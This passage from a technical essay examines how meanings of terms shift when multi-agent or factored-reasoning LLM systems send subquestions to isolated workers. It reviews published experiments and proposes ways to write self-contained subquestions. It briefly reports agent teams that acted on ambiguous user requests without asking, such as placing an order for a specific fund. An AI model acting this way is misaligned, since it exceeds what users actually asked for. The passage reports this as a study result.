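| Step-by-step reasoning, one context | 86.0% | 21.3 | 9.6% |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 28.7% |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 | 33.6% |

Moving the subquestions into separate contexts lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, or about 46 of the 1,200 questions. Not all of this loss was due to drift, because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that were unanswerable without more context. When such a subquestion came back unanswered, the model might send it out again and fail again instead of repairing it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed this while reading the transcripts but did not count how often it happened. Unanswered subquestions are easy to spot in a transcript, whereas a worker that misreads a term returns an answer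 that looks normal.

An isolated worker also lacks context unrelated to definitions, including the answer options and the facts found in earlier steps. However, a misread term left the score unchanged if it didn't alter the choice between the options, and terms can also shift within a single context. The 3.8 points therefore measure the net loss from missing context in general, and the amount of drift could be smaller or larger.

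The researchers had also revised their prompts before they took these measurements. The prompts contained worked examples based on 14 questions, and the researchers changed these to fix faults they saw in the output, such as subquestions that didn't make sense alone. A system without such revisions might do worse.

The last column of the table helps estimate how often a misreading changes the final answer. The researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step, let it redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. With separate contexts, it changed in about a third of cases. If misread terms change the final answer as often as planted mistakes do, about two-thirds of misreadings leave that answer unchanged, and a count of wrong final answers will miss them.

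Separate contexts protected most against misleading cues when the user suggested a wrong answer. The losses of 3.6 and 11.3 points given earlier average this test with a second one, which had little effect on either method. Subtracting the losses in the table from the ordinary scores leaves about 73% for separate contexts, 65% for step-by-step reasoning and 57% for subquestions in one context. Subquestions gave no protection unless they were answered in separate contexts. Pasting the whole parent question into every subquestion, to make sure that no definition is missing, may also bring back the user's suggestion.

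### Two failures from Atom of Thoughts

In the method described by Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, a model divides a question into subquestions and notes which ones depend on the answers to others. It answers the independent ones, treats their answers as known facts, and combines the remaining subquestions into a simpler question that should have the same answer as the original. It then repeats the process with the simpler question. The meaning can change with each rewriting, and the paper includes two runs in which the new subquestions no longer served the original question.

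In the first, the question was "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?" The expected answer is no, because although Ajuga is a genus, "cypress" is a common name for various conifers. One sentence the model quoted in its first attempt mentions a genus called *Cupressus*, and the model answered that Cypress is a genus. It then rewrote the second subquestion as "Cypress is a genus, Is Ajuga a genus?", which states the error as fact and asks only about Ajuga. Teng and colleagues present this as a case where the answer to one part passes for an answer to the whole. It also looks like drift, since the first subanswer is true if "Cypress" means *Cupressus* and false if it means what English speakers call cypresses. Isolation can't be the only cause, however, because the parent question didn't define the term either.

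The second question asked for the executive producer of "the film that has a score composed by Jerry Goldsmith". The model found four such films and the executive producers of three of them. It rewrote one subquestion as just "Who is the executive producer?", with no film named, although the instructions explicitly required a question that could be solved without outside information. The answer was Steven Spielberg, while the expected answer was Ronald Shusett, for *Alien*. The subquestion was missing context, but no term had changed meaning. The parent question was also faulty, because Spielberg was executive producer of *Innerspace*, which has a Goldsmith score, so the answer fits the question as worded.

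It is unclear how often meanings shift when models answer subquestions. Teng and colleagues write that poor decomposition "occurs frequently in practice", but they give no number, and they mean mistakes about which subquestions depend on which. They also tested the method with parts removed. On 1,000 mathematics problems, it scored 83.6% in full, 82.9% when the model rewrote the question without any subquestions to guide it, and 82.7% when it had only the first subquestion. They conclude that imperfect guidance can be worse than none, but the support is weak because the last two scores differ by two problems in 1,000. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is also little evidence that the model misread a word.

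The method did well overall despite the failures. On questions that require several facts, GPT-4o mini scored 80.6 with the method and 67.2 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference answer.

### From a product report to an advertisement

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a text keeps its meaning as agents pass it along. An engineer agent interpreted a technical report on a product. An advertising agent saw only that interpretation and drafted an advertisement, and a product manager agent saw only the draft and polished it. GPT-5 then compared the final advertisement with the original report and scored it from 1 (full agreement) to 10 (fabrication).

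The researchers ran each of five reports three times. The average scores for the five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33, with an overall mean of 6.4. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement leaves out important limits on a claim, and 7 to 8 means it is seriously inaccurate.

Huang and colleagues call this semantic drift, but their score covers every kind of distortion. They sorted 61 distortions into 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications. They have no category for changed terms, though some may be among the omissions. In one example from the scoring instructions, a product that is waterproof only in a pool becomes "beach-ready" in the advertisement. "Waterproof" had a narrow meaning in the report, but the advertisement relied on the usual one. Rereading the 32 omissions would show how many involve a similar change in meaning.

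The score of 6.4 is not a reliable measure of the effect of handoffs. A language model assigned the scores, and they are ranks on a scale, so the distance from 3 to 4 need not equal the distance from 7 to 8. All 15 runs went through all three agents, so there was no comparison with a single agent writing an advertisement from the full report. That agent might also have exaggerated, since advertisements usually do. The agents were not told to preserve the report's meaning. In factored reasoning, workers also answer separate questions instead of all rewriting one text, although each agent here saw as little of the original as an isolated worker would.

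### Ambiguity that no agent queried

Another of their experiments came closer to capturing the point where a meaning shifts. They gave four ambiguous requests to small teams of GPT-4o agents, two to a travel-booking team and two to a trading team. They ran each request three times, and in all 12 runs the first agent chose an interpretation and acted on it without asking the user. An agent on the travel team picked a Springfield without checking which one the user meant. An agent on the trading team turned a general request for "ARK funds" into an order for a specific fund. When GPT-4o received such requests on its own, it did ask the user.

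These runs count ambiguities that an agent failed to query. They don't count changed meanings, because a guess can be right. The researchers also made the requests ambiguous on purpose. Still, the contrast matters for anyone who tests a model in ordinary conversation and assumes it will behave the same way as part of a system. For two of the four requests, the first agent replaced the ambiguous phrase with a definite one, and the later agents could not tell that it was a guess. The researchers did not assess those later agents, because the text that reached them no longer gave enough reason to ask.

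In a third experiment, an agent divided market research for a new coffee shop among three workers, and GPT-5 rated how much their work overlapped. All 18 runs had some overlap. The overlap was greater when the workers could also see the user's original request, even though sharing the parent question is an obvious remedy for missing context. Overlapping work is not a changed term, but it can also cause double counting if someone adds up the results, as when two workers both counted the prime number 5.

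Something similar may have happened in a product that people use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) introduces a feature in which a lead agent plans the research and other agents carry it out. The agents mentioned earlier, which covered the 2021 chip shortage and 2025 supply chains, were part of this system. They may have taken one short instruction to mean different years, which would make this a case of divergent readings. ByteByteGo cites this as an example of duplicated work but doesn't report how often such cases occurred.

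If the lead agent in such a system got back only a short result, it would have trouble noticing that another agent had misread a term. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an agent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments). That leaves little room to explain, for example, which orders the agent treated as "recent". Anthropic recommends this kind of isolation when there are clear criteria for what to extract.

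### Categories that could hide a changed term

The best-known list of failures in teams of agents is MAST. For its first version, human experts identified 14 kinds of failure across five open-source systems and 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the later dataset has more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven systems.

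*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists rates for the MAST categories, including 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification, 7.4% for straying from the task, 2.8% for losing earlier parts of the conversation, and 0.8% for withholding information from another agent. Suppose the lead agent doesn't pass on the definition of "active user", and a worker counts everyone who logged in. An annotator could reasonably classify this as withholding information, failing to ask, or straying from the task. The rates describe communication failures in general, and adding some of them would not give an upper limit for drift, because the same error could also count as disobeying the task's specification (11.8%).

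Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used finer categories, including misread questions and mismatched interpretations. They compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. The agents were open-weight models, from ones with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS-120B. A wrong framing of the problem persisted across rounds in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

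That 60% is much too broad to be a rate of drift, because a group can frame a problem wrongly while using every word correctly. The agents also saw one another's replies, which probably helped with the narrower errors. Pitre and colleagues found that misread questions and mismatched interpretations were among the easier errors to correct during a debate, while a wrong framing that the group had come to share often lasted to the end. Workers in factored reasoning are isolated, so one who misreads a question can't discover the mistake through discussion.

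The rate of wrong framing did not change significantly with the number of agents, their roles, whether they had a hierarchy, or the choice of model. Letting the agents look up documents reduced it, and on two sets of questions cut the overall failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. This is some reason to expect that giving agents the information they lack will help more than adding agents, though the documents supplied facts of all kinds, not just definitions.

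*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) gives the clearest description of drift, but no numbers. It reports on a platform where several agents analysed industrial data. Nothing ensured that they all used the same version of the definitions, so one agent could work from version 1 of the list of factory stations while another worked from version 2, each following its own version correctly. Agents could also use different names for one thing, such as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" and "North Machining Area". This is the reverse of drift, and it can lead whoever combines the answers to count one station three times.

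### Frequency in current models

Isolated workers are still common. In Anthropic's coding tool, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, and only a "fork" inherits the whole conversation (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). So the conditions that produce drift persist in current systems, but the studies above don't show how often drift occurs in those systems. Most of the studies' figures come from older or smaller models, and newer models may write more complete subquestions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is often no consensus on how to measure the frequency of failures, even for single agents.

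The harm from missing definitions depends on how often a subquestion lacks a definition it needs, how often the worker then answers wrongly, and how often the wrong subanswer changes the final answer. There is some evidence about the second and third. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30% of Wu and Xiao's questions wrong when they withheld definitions, and a planted mistake changed about a third of the final answers in the 2023 experiment. These figures come from different models and tasks, and neither measures how often terms are misread, so multiplying them gives only a rough idea. If one subquestion in ten lacked a definition it needed, about 1% of subquestions would get a wrong answer that changed the final answer (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.34). With 20 independent subquestions, the chance of at least one such error would be about 18%.

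The "one in ten" is invented, because none of these studies measured how often ordinary subquestions lack a necessary definition. Someone who runs such a system could measure this more easily than the other two numbers, by comparing a random sample of subquestions with their parent questions. The same sample can show how many subanswers rest on a changed meaning. If a careful reader checks 100 subanswers and finds none that do, the true rate is probably below 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Even at 3%, 46% of parent questions with 20 subquestions would have at least one changed term, if the shifts were independent.

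## Writing a subquestion that carries its definitions

Someone who has found the words that matter still has to convey their meanings to the workers. A *self-contained subquestion* is one whose intended meaning a worker can recover from its own text. Choi and colleagues require that a sentence rewritten to stand alone be interpretable without any context and be true in the same circumstances as the original was in its context. Both conditions carry over to questions. In the notation used earlier, if *q* is the draft and *q*′ is the rewritten version, A(*q*′, *E*ᵥ) must equal A(*q*, *E*ₚ) whatever defaults the worker brings. A rewrite can meet the first condition but fail the second if it is a clear question but not the one required to answer the parent question.

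### Five ways to pass on a definition

Take the question about revenue per active user, and suppose it concerns June 2026, so that "the last 30 days" end on 30 June. The draft for the second worker is "How many active users does the shop have?", which invites a count of logins. There are five ways to repair it:

| Method | Text the worker receives |
|---|---|
| Replace the term | How many people bought something from the shop from 1 to 30 June 2026? |
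| Restate the definition | An active user is a person who bought something from the shop from 1 to 30 June 2026. How many active users did the shop have? |
| Attach a glossary | How many active users did the shop have on 30 June 2026? Use the definitions in the attached list. |
| Invent a label | A J30 is a person who bought something from the shop from 1 to 30 June 2026. How many J30s were there? |
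| Pass down the parent question | Has the shop's monthly revenue per active user risen from last year's $20? An active user is someone who bought something within the last 30 days. The month is June 2026. Your part is to find the number of active users. |

Replacing a term with its definition means the worker can't misread the term. But if the worker then returns a count of June buyers, whoever recomposes the answers needs a note that this is the number of active users. The longer wording also gets clumsy if the term occurs several times.

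A *restated definition* keeps the term, which makes the subanswer easy to match to the parent question. However, whoever answers the subquestion may still use the usual meaning of "active user" instead of the definition, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

A *glossary* is one list of definitions that every worker receives. A wrong entry gives every worker the same wrong meaning, but correcting it fixes the meaning for everyone, as long as no old copies remain in use. Workers also have to look up every word used in the glossary's sense, and no others. If the glossary defines a "return" as a product sent back, a worker asked about the return on an advertising campaign may count returned products.

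An invented label such as "J30" has no usual meaning that could be mistaken for the given definition. Wu and Xiao found that familiar words with special definitions caused more errors than invented words, which is some support for using such a label. The label should be meaningless, since a phrase like "engaged customer" has its own associations. Labels are tiring to read, though, and people start to mix them up when there are a few dozen.

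Passing down the parent question avoids the risk of choosing the wrong definition or rewriting it badly. But the worker now knows that $20 is the figure to beat, and may try to answer the whole question or repeat another worker's part of it.

### Exact replacement

Philosophers and logicians have two standard requirements for a definition. It must let you replace the defined term, so that every sentence containing the term has an equivalent sentence without it, and it must add no new facts. "Active users are the 40,000 people who bought something in June" fails the second requirement because it includes the count that the worker is supposed to find.

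Trying to eliminate a term often exposes gaps in its definition. "Active" really has two blanks to fill, a person *p* and a date *d*:

Active(*p*, *d*) = *p* bought something from the shop on at least one of the 30 days ending on *d*.

The question "What share of May's active users were still active in June?" then becomes "Of the people who bought something in the 30 days ending on 31 May, what share also bought something in the 30 days ending on 30 June?" Copying the phrase "within the last 30 days" into both places would have made the worker compare June with itself. Replacement doesn't work for the question "How many users were inactive in June?" because the definition doesn't specify who counts as a user. Users could be everyone with an account or everyone who ever visited the site, and someone has to decide which before a worker starts counting.

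Some terms can't be replaced with a definition. If the parent question explains "serious complaint" only through three examples, the worker needs those examples. A circular definition, such as "an active user is a user who is active on the site", repeats the term it should replace. The question "How does the annual report define 'active user'?" is about the term itself, so the term must stay.

### When two variables share a name

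Replacement can also go wrong through *variable capture*, in which a variable from the parent question takes on the value of a different variable with the same name in the subquestion. Suppose the parent question sets *x* = 100 and calls an order "large" if it is worth more than *x* dollars. Someone drafts this subquestion separately:

"Let *x* be the average value of an order in June. How many large orders did the shop receive in June?"

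Replacing "large" by its definition gives:

"Let *x* be the average value of an order in June. How many orders worth more than *x* dollars did the shop receive in June?"

If the average order was worth $30, the worker will count every order above $30 instead of only those above $100. The definition and the draft were each correct, and the error arose only when someone combined them.

The remedy is to rename the subquestion's variable before the replacement, using a *fresh name*, one that appears in neither the subquestion nor the definition. If the June average is renamed *m*, the subquestion can ask for orders worth more than *x* dollars, where *x* = 100, and *x* can't be confused with *m*. If the parent variable's value is known, it's simpler still to write "$100". A program can create fresh names by appending the subquestion's number to each variable's name.

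Many systems use placeholders for earlier answers, and these can also become ambiguous. If "Answer 1" refers to the first subanswer and a worker divides its own subquestion further, the new parts will have an "Answer 1" too. Longer numbers such as "Answer 3.1" distinguish them. Ordinary phrases can change meaning as well, as "people who bought something from the shop" does when it becomes part of a subquestion about a rival shop.

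### Definitions that use other definitions

A careful parent question may define an active user as a person who bought something, and also define "bought" (does a cancelled order count?) and "person" (do two accounts at one address count once?). Suppose every definition uses two other defined terms, except at the bottom level, where definitions use only plain words. Replacing every defined term with its definition adds one definition at the first level, two at the second and four at the third, doubling each time, for a total of 2ᵈ − 1 over *d* levels. With ten levels and 20 words per definition, a single term grows to 1,023 definitions and more than 20,000 words.

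Most of that text may be repetition. If each level below the first has only two distinct terms, there are only 19 different definitions, and stating each once takes 380 words. So replacing a term with its definition works well when the definition uses plain words, but a term defined using other terms needs a short list of definitions, each placed before the ones that rely on it.

Sending too many definitions also wastes tokens. Suppose a glossary has 40 definitions of 50 tokens each, and there are 200 subquestions. Sending the whole glossary with each subquestion takes 40 × 50 × 200 = 400,000 tokens. If each subquestion needs only two definitions, sending just those takes 2 × 50 × 200 = 20,000. Replacing the terms with their definitions takes about the same number if each term occurs once. Sending a 3,000-token parent question with every subquestion would take 600,000.

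The methods that use fewer tokens require someone to choose the right definitions for each subquestion. Missing one in a hundred of the 400 definitions leaves up to four subquestions without a definition they need. Sending every worker a glossary removes that risk, and a short glossary uses few tokens, with five definitions sent to all 200 workers taking 50,000 tokens.

Giving a model less to read may help or hurt, depending on the model. Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Then Focus*, rewrote customer-service calls as short statements that each made sense alone. They then asked nine models whether the company should stop offering the customer a product, showing them either all the statements or only those about the product. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, GLM-4.7-flash rose from 0.58 with all the statements to 0.79 with the selection,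 while Qwen3-32B fell from 0.63 to 0.56. With only 66 calls, the gaps for single models are uncertain, but the mixed results are a reason to try both formats on the model that will answer the subquestion.

### Letting a model rewrite the subquestion

Recent systems leave much of this rewriting to a language model. In *PRISMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages. They instruct its planner to "Preserve all qualifiers (temporal, spatial, conditional)" and to make each subquestion self-contained once earlier answers are filled in. The worker receives only the subquestion and the retrieved documents. An inspector model also receives the parent question. If the inspector flags a problem with the subquestion, a rewriter revises it using the inspector's explanation. The rewriter must resolve ambiguity and keep the original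 intent without adding entities or facts. If the only problem is missing evidence, it must leave the wording unchanged.

One example asks what year the man who wrote *The First Blast of the Trumpet Against the Monstruous Regiment of Women* died. The first worker correctly named John Knox, so the second subquestion asked when John Knox died. The documents mentioned several men of that name, and the worker answered 1790, the year a philanthropist called John Knox died. A second inspector caught the mistake, and the system searched again, this time for the John Knox who wrote that book. The worker then gave the right year, 1572. Replacing the description with the bare name had removed the words that identified the man, so a placeholder should receive both the name and the description.

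It's unclear how much PRISMA gains from rewriting subquestions, because no test removes the rewriter alone. Removing the inspector that calls the rewriter lowered exactly correct answers on one test set from 30.6% to 24.6%, but that inspector also orders new searches when the documents are inadequate. On the 347 questions that the full system failed, the inspectors flagged 2,555 errors and attributed only 39 of them, or 1.5%, to a subquestion. That figure doesn't measure how often drift occurs, because Liu and colleagues told the inspector to fault a subquestion only for clear problems, and it accepted the subquestion about John Knox.

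The system in *D2F-ReAG* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) rewrites later subquestions whenever it judges an earlier answer reliable. For a question about which of two film directors died later, it changed the last subquestion from "Which year is later?" to "Which year is later, 1988 or 1990?" The new version can be answered without seeing the earlier answers, but the 1988 is doubtful. A passage that another system found for the same question gives 1952 as the year that director died. The final answer was still right, because 1990 is later than both. Rewriting put an uncertain subanswer into the next question, where the worker had no reason to check it. This paper doesn't report a test without rewriting either.

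The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves whole questions, not subquestions. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) compared two uses of background text with the answer removed. They either placed it before the original question or had a model use it to rewrite the question, which they then asked without the background text. The rewritten questions scored 13.5 percentage points higher on average. The advantage disappeared when one model rewrote and answered in a single pass, and was inconsistent on test sets that demanded more reasoning.

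These results favour a separate rewriting step, but the average probably overstates the benefit. The rewriting model had seen the correct answer, which isn't available to someone dividing a real question. A judge model discarded rewrites that revealed more about the answer than the original did, but subtler hints may have survived.

### What stand-alone sentences teach

Researchers had worked for years on a simpler version of the problem, rewriting single sentences so that they make sense outside their documents. This is hard even for people. In a study by Choi and colleagues, two experts checked 100 sentences and judged 78.5% of the human rewrites and 67.5% of a 2021 model's rewrites sufficient and correct. Annotators had already set aside roughly a tenth of all sentences as impossible to fix with small edits. In a pilot, rewriting 10% to 20% of the sentences required the full document,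 so a rewriter who sees only the nearest paragraph will sometimes miss a definition.

Replacing pronouns is not enough to make a sentence clear on its own. In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) had a model list the parts of a sentence that depend on something else, find the text that clarifies each one, and then rewrite the sentence. With GPT-4o, this method scored 0.50 on a measure of how closely the edits match human ones, compared with 0.37 for a plain request to rewrite and 0.41 for an older system that replaced only pronouns and other references. The measure counts matching words, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a sentence kept its meaning.

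Rewriting alone can change a sentence's meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence that calls a man named Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". Shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", it may lead a fact-checker to a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions are judged true, so comparing the verdicts would not reveal that "architect" had changed meaning. In an example from *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a conference speaker describes what a cyberattack could do in a hypothetical scenario, and a summary turns this into a warning about a real threat.

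Other rewrites settle a question that the original left open. In *Text Modular Networks*, Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) trained a system to phrase subquestions in the style most familiar to its answering model. From "How many years did it take for the services sector to rebound?" it produced "When did the services sector start to take a dip?" The new wording makes the subquestion answerable, but it also means the rebound is timed from the start of the decline rather than the end. Majurski and Matuszek give a rewrite that narrows the question further. The original asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, while the new version asks in which part of the spectrum those lasers operate, so "solid-state lasers" would answer only the original.

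Several precautions reduce the danger. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, want a rewritten claim to stand alone while adding as little as possible, since every addition could be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues state the rule as "resolve and restate, never to invent or expand". Metropolitansky and Larson's system puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that readers can see which parts are guesses. If the context doesn't show which of two meanings is right, the system does not rewrite the sentence. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise require the model to stop in that case.

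Conditions such as dates and exclusions are easier to check when they are written separately from the main claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Splitting this claim into short facts produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which loses both conditions. Their system keeps that short fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as labelled parts, so a checker can mark one of them wrong without rejecting the rest. A subquestion can likewise put the date, the place and the exclusions on separate lines.

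Metropolitansky and Larson also suggest a way to test whether a claim needs more context. They write a second version with as much context as possible, look for evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. "John Smith supports government regulations" may be true of electric vehicles, which he was discussing, but false of health care. Adding the court's name to "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" wouldn't change the verdict, because only one court fits. Answering a sample of subquestions in both a short and a full version would show where the short one leaves out too much, although the architect example shows that the evidence should be compared as well as the answers.

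### Passing down the whole parent question

Sending everything means nobody has to guess what a worker will need. Someone rewriting the question can drop a condition or, when choosing what background to include, overlook a definition. Majurski and Matuszek found that the original question with its background did about as well as the rewritten question on the more demanding test sets. Adding the background to the rewritten question made results more dependable across test sets but reduced the average gain.

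Letting every worker read the user's request also has the two drawbacks described earlier. If the user suggests an answer, it may sway the worker, and workers who can all read the request duplicate more of one another's work.

The definitions and the suggestive text are usually in different sentences, so a subquestion can include the definitions without the suggestive text. A worker counting active users needs the 30-day rule but not the $20 figure. PRISMA's arrangement is a sensible model because the inspectors and the rewriter see the parent question while the worker does not. But a rewriter who knows the hoped-for answer can still reveal it in the wording. A definition can also include an opinion, as in "active users, meaning real customers and not the inflated login count".

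The full parent question is worth sending when its meaning can't be separated from its argument, or when it explains a term only through a long series of examples. The sender should first delete any suggested answer and tell the worker exactly which part to answer.

### A procedure for each subquestion

1. Write out the definition of each marked term in the subquestion, filling in the date, the place and any exclusions. If you can't state a question without the term, find out what the definition is missing.
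2. Give every variable in the subquestion a fresh name, or replace it by its value.
3. Replace the term if its definition is short and in plain words. Otherwise restate the definition beside the question, and consider an invented label if the usual meaning is strong.
4. If a definition relies on others, list each one once, before the definition that uses it.
5. When inserting an earlier answer, include the description that identifies it, and mark it as a finding if it is uncertain.
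6. Compare the result with the parent question, and check that no condition has disappeared and no new one has crept in. If two meanings remain possible, ask whoever posed the question.
7. Record which term in the parent question the subanswer belongs to, so that the person recomposing the answers knows that "June buyers" are the active users.

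## Whether glossaries and restated definitions prevent the shift

A definition prevents drift only if the worker reads and applies it. Survey researchers have tested this with people, because official statistics go wrong when respondents interpret "job" or "household furniture" in their own way. In 2026, several groups ran comparable tests on language models. All these experiments used standalone questions rather than subquestions, so they show how well a definition works for one worker before answers are combined.

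### Defining "household furniture" by telephone

In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (2004), Schober, Conrad and Fricker had 55 US Census Bureau interviewers telephone 109 people and ask each 12 questions from government surveys. One question was "Has Kelly purchased or had expenses for household furniture?" The respondents answered from fictional documents, such as receipts and floor plans, so the researchers knew the right answers. Half of each person's documents were easy, such as a receipt for an end table, and half were hard, such as a receipt for a floor lamp. The official definition of household furniture excludes lamps, so the right answer for the lamp is no.

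The interviewers had about an hour's training on the official definitions but never saw the documents. One group read out each question and left its meaning to the respondent, which is standard practice in many surveys. Two groups gave a definition only when a respondent asked for one, and two could also volunteer it. Respondents in every group got nearly all the easy questions right. The table gives the results for the hard ones, with accuracy as reported by Conrad and Schober (2005) in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*:

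| When interviewers gave definitions | Hard questions answered correctly | Median interview |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| On request, reading the official text | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| On request, in their own words | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| On request or unprompted, reading the official text | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| On request or unprompted, in their own words | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

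Definitions on request roughly doubled accuracy, but many respondents didn't realise they needed one. When respondents could ask for definitions, they did so on only 47% of the hard questions. Accuracy was highest when interviewers could volunteer explanations in their own words, but those interviews took more than three times as long as the standard ones. Across the five groups, each extra minute was associated with about seven more percentage points of accuracy. Interviewers spent part of that time explaining terms to people whose documents were easy.

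An isolated worker can't have this kind of conversation. An interviewer who heard a long pause, or a remark about a tuition discount in return for work, could reply with the relevant rule, but whoever writes a subquestion has to guess in advance which rule the worker will need. A wrong guess gives the worker a rule that doesn't help, as when someone with a receipt for a lamp is told that furniture includes tables and chairs. In 46 cases, interviewers gave accurate parts of a definition that had nothing to do with the respondent's document, and only 15 of those answers (33%) were right, hardly better than with no definition.

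Hard cases are rarer outside the laboratory. Conrad and Schober also asked 227 people from a national sample ten questions without definitions, then asked them again a week later. When the second interviewer could explain the terms, 22% of answers changed, compared with 11% when the interviewer could not. They estimate that about 11% of cases were hard in this sense. If people get 98% of easy cases right, as they did in a follow-up experiment, overall accuracy would be about 90% with standard wording and 97% with explanations volunteered in conversation.

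Conrad and Schober concluded in *Clarifying question meaning in a household telephone survey* (2000) that pretesting and rewording alone cannot easily remove such misunderstandings. A question about whether someone did "any work for pay" last week is already about as simple as it can be. Adding every rule about what counts as pay would make it longer, even for the many people who don't need the rules.

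### Definitions that people don't open

A glossary is like a definition on request, because the worker has to decide to consult it. *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification* (Conrad and Schober, 2001) describes a computer version of the telephone experiment in which people could click on a term to see its definition. People who knew only that definitions were available opened them for about 23% of questions and got 49% of the hard questions right. Another group, warned that they would probably answer wrongly without the definitions, opened them for 81% of questions and got 79% of the hard ones right.

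An attached glossary should come with a warning that familiar words in the question have special meanings. People who saw the warning looked up more terms, but it didn't help them tell which ones they had misunderstood. With or without the warning, people opened definitions about as often for easy documents as for hard ones.

People also look up terms more often when a misunderstanding would hurt them. In another experiment, participants had a floor plan with a den that someone used as a bedroom. Those who needed the number of bedrooms to find the rent in a table looked up "bedroom" and similar terms in 48% of hard cases, compared with 23% for those who only had to report the number in a survey. Conrad and Schober suggest that survey respondents have little reason to doubt ordinary words that somebody else chose, and lose nothing if they misread one. A person answering a subquestion is in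 much the same position.

A restated definition removes the need to look anything up. Conrad and Schober (2001) describe a trial in which one version of the question "How many people live in this house?" added the rule that excludes students living at college, which people needed in the hard cases. Another version added an irrelevant rule about live-in servants. The irrelevant rule made people open the full definition more often, in 43% of hard cases instead of 25%, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 47%, which could be chance. People who saw the relevant rule opened the full definition about as often as those who saw no rule, presumably because they already had what they needed. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the version with the relevant rule, which is the closest to a restated definition.

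*Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification* (Spiegelman and Conrad, 2025) tested definitions in an online survey of 1,014 people. One group saw no definitions, and six others had a definition with each question, as text, as a recording or as both. Some definitions were dense paragraphs like those on government forms, while others were shorter, with bold key words and bullet points. For example, the short definition of watching television excluded streamed shows and films. Both styles brought answers closer to the intended meaning, and a short text with a short recording worked better than either alone. The short bulleted style is easy to copy in a written subquestion.

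### Models with and without the source definition

Language models don't get bored by long definitions, so the survey results may not carry over to them. Wu and Xiao tested models more directly, using the invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Each question offered four answers. Before generating any text, they had decided which terms would be familiar words with new meanings, which would be invented words, and which would keep their usual meanings. These are the error rates without definitions on 456 of the questions:

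| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Familiar word in its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The models also made errors on words in their usual meaning, so some questions were hard for other reasons. Subtracting the bottom row from the top one gives 29 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32 for GPT-6-astra. This only roughly estimates the extra errors that came from redefining familiar words, because each type of word had its own questions. It is still one of the few figures that come close to measuring drift itself, since Wu and Xiao designed the groups to differ in what the words meant. It doesn't show how often redefined familiar words occur in ordinary documents.

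DeepSeek V4 Flash also answered the full set of 761 questions with three kinds of definition:

| Definition supplied | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | | |
| Original definition from the source | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Explanation that a model drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's own explanation, without the source | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

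The last row shows that having a definition is not enough. In that test, the term's field was identified, but DeepSeek had to explain the term from prior knowledge. Its explanations spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected. Telling an isolated worker to "define your terms first" is therefore unlikely to prevent drift, although it may expose a wrong meaning to someone who knows the right one.

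Some of the gain from real definitions may have come from matching words between the definition and the answer options. A simple rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the drafted explanation would get 69% of the 456 questions right. Wu and Xiao also looked at 180 questions where no option stood out by sharing more words with any of the three texts. Accuracy on these was 62% without a definition, 91% with the source definition and 54% with DeepSeek's own explanation, so the source definition still had an advantage.

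A paraphrased definition can be worse than the original. On questions about terms from Reddit communities' glossaries, the original entries corrected 243 errors and made 9 right answers wrong, while drafted explanations corrected 171 and made 58 wrong. The comparison favours the originals because the models that wrote the questions had seen them. The result is still a reason to copy a definition word for word when it is short enough, and to check any paraphrase against the original.

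### Why contracts were harder

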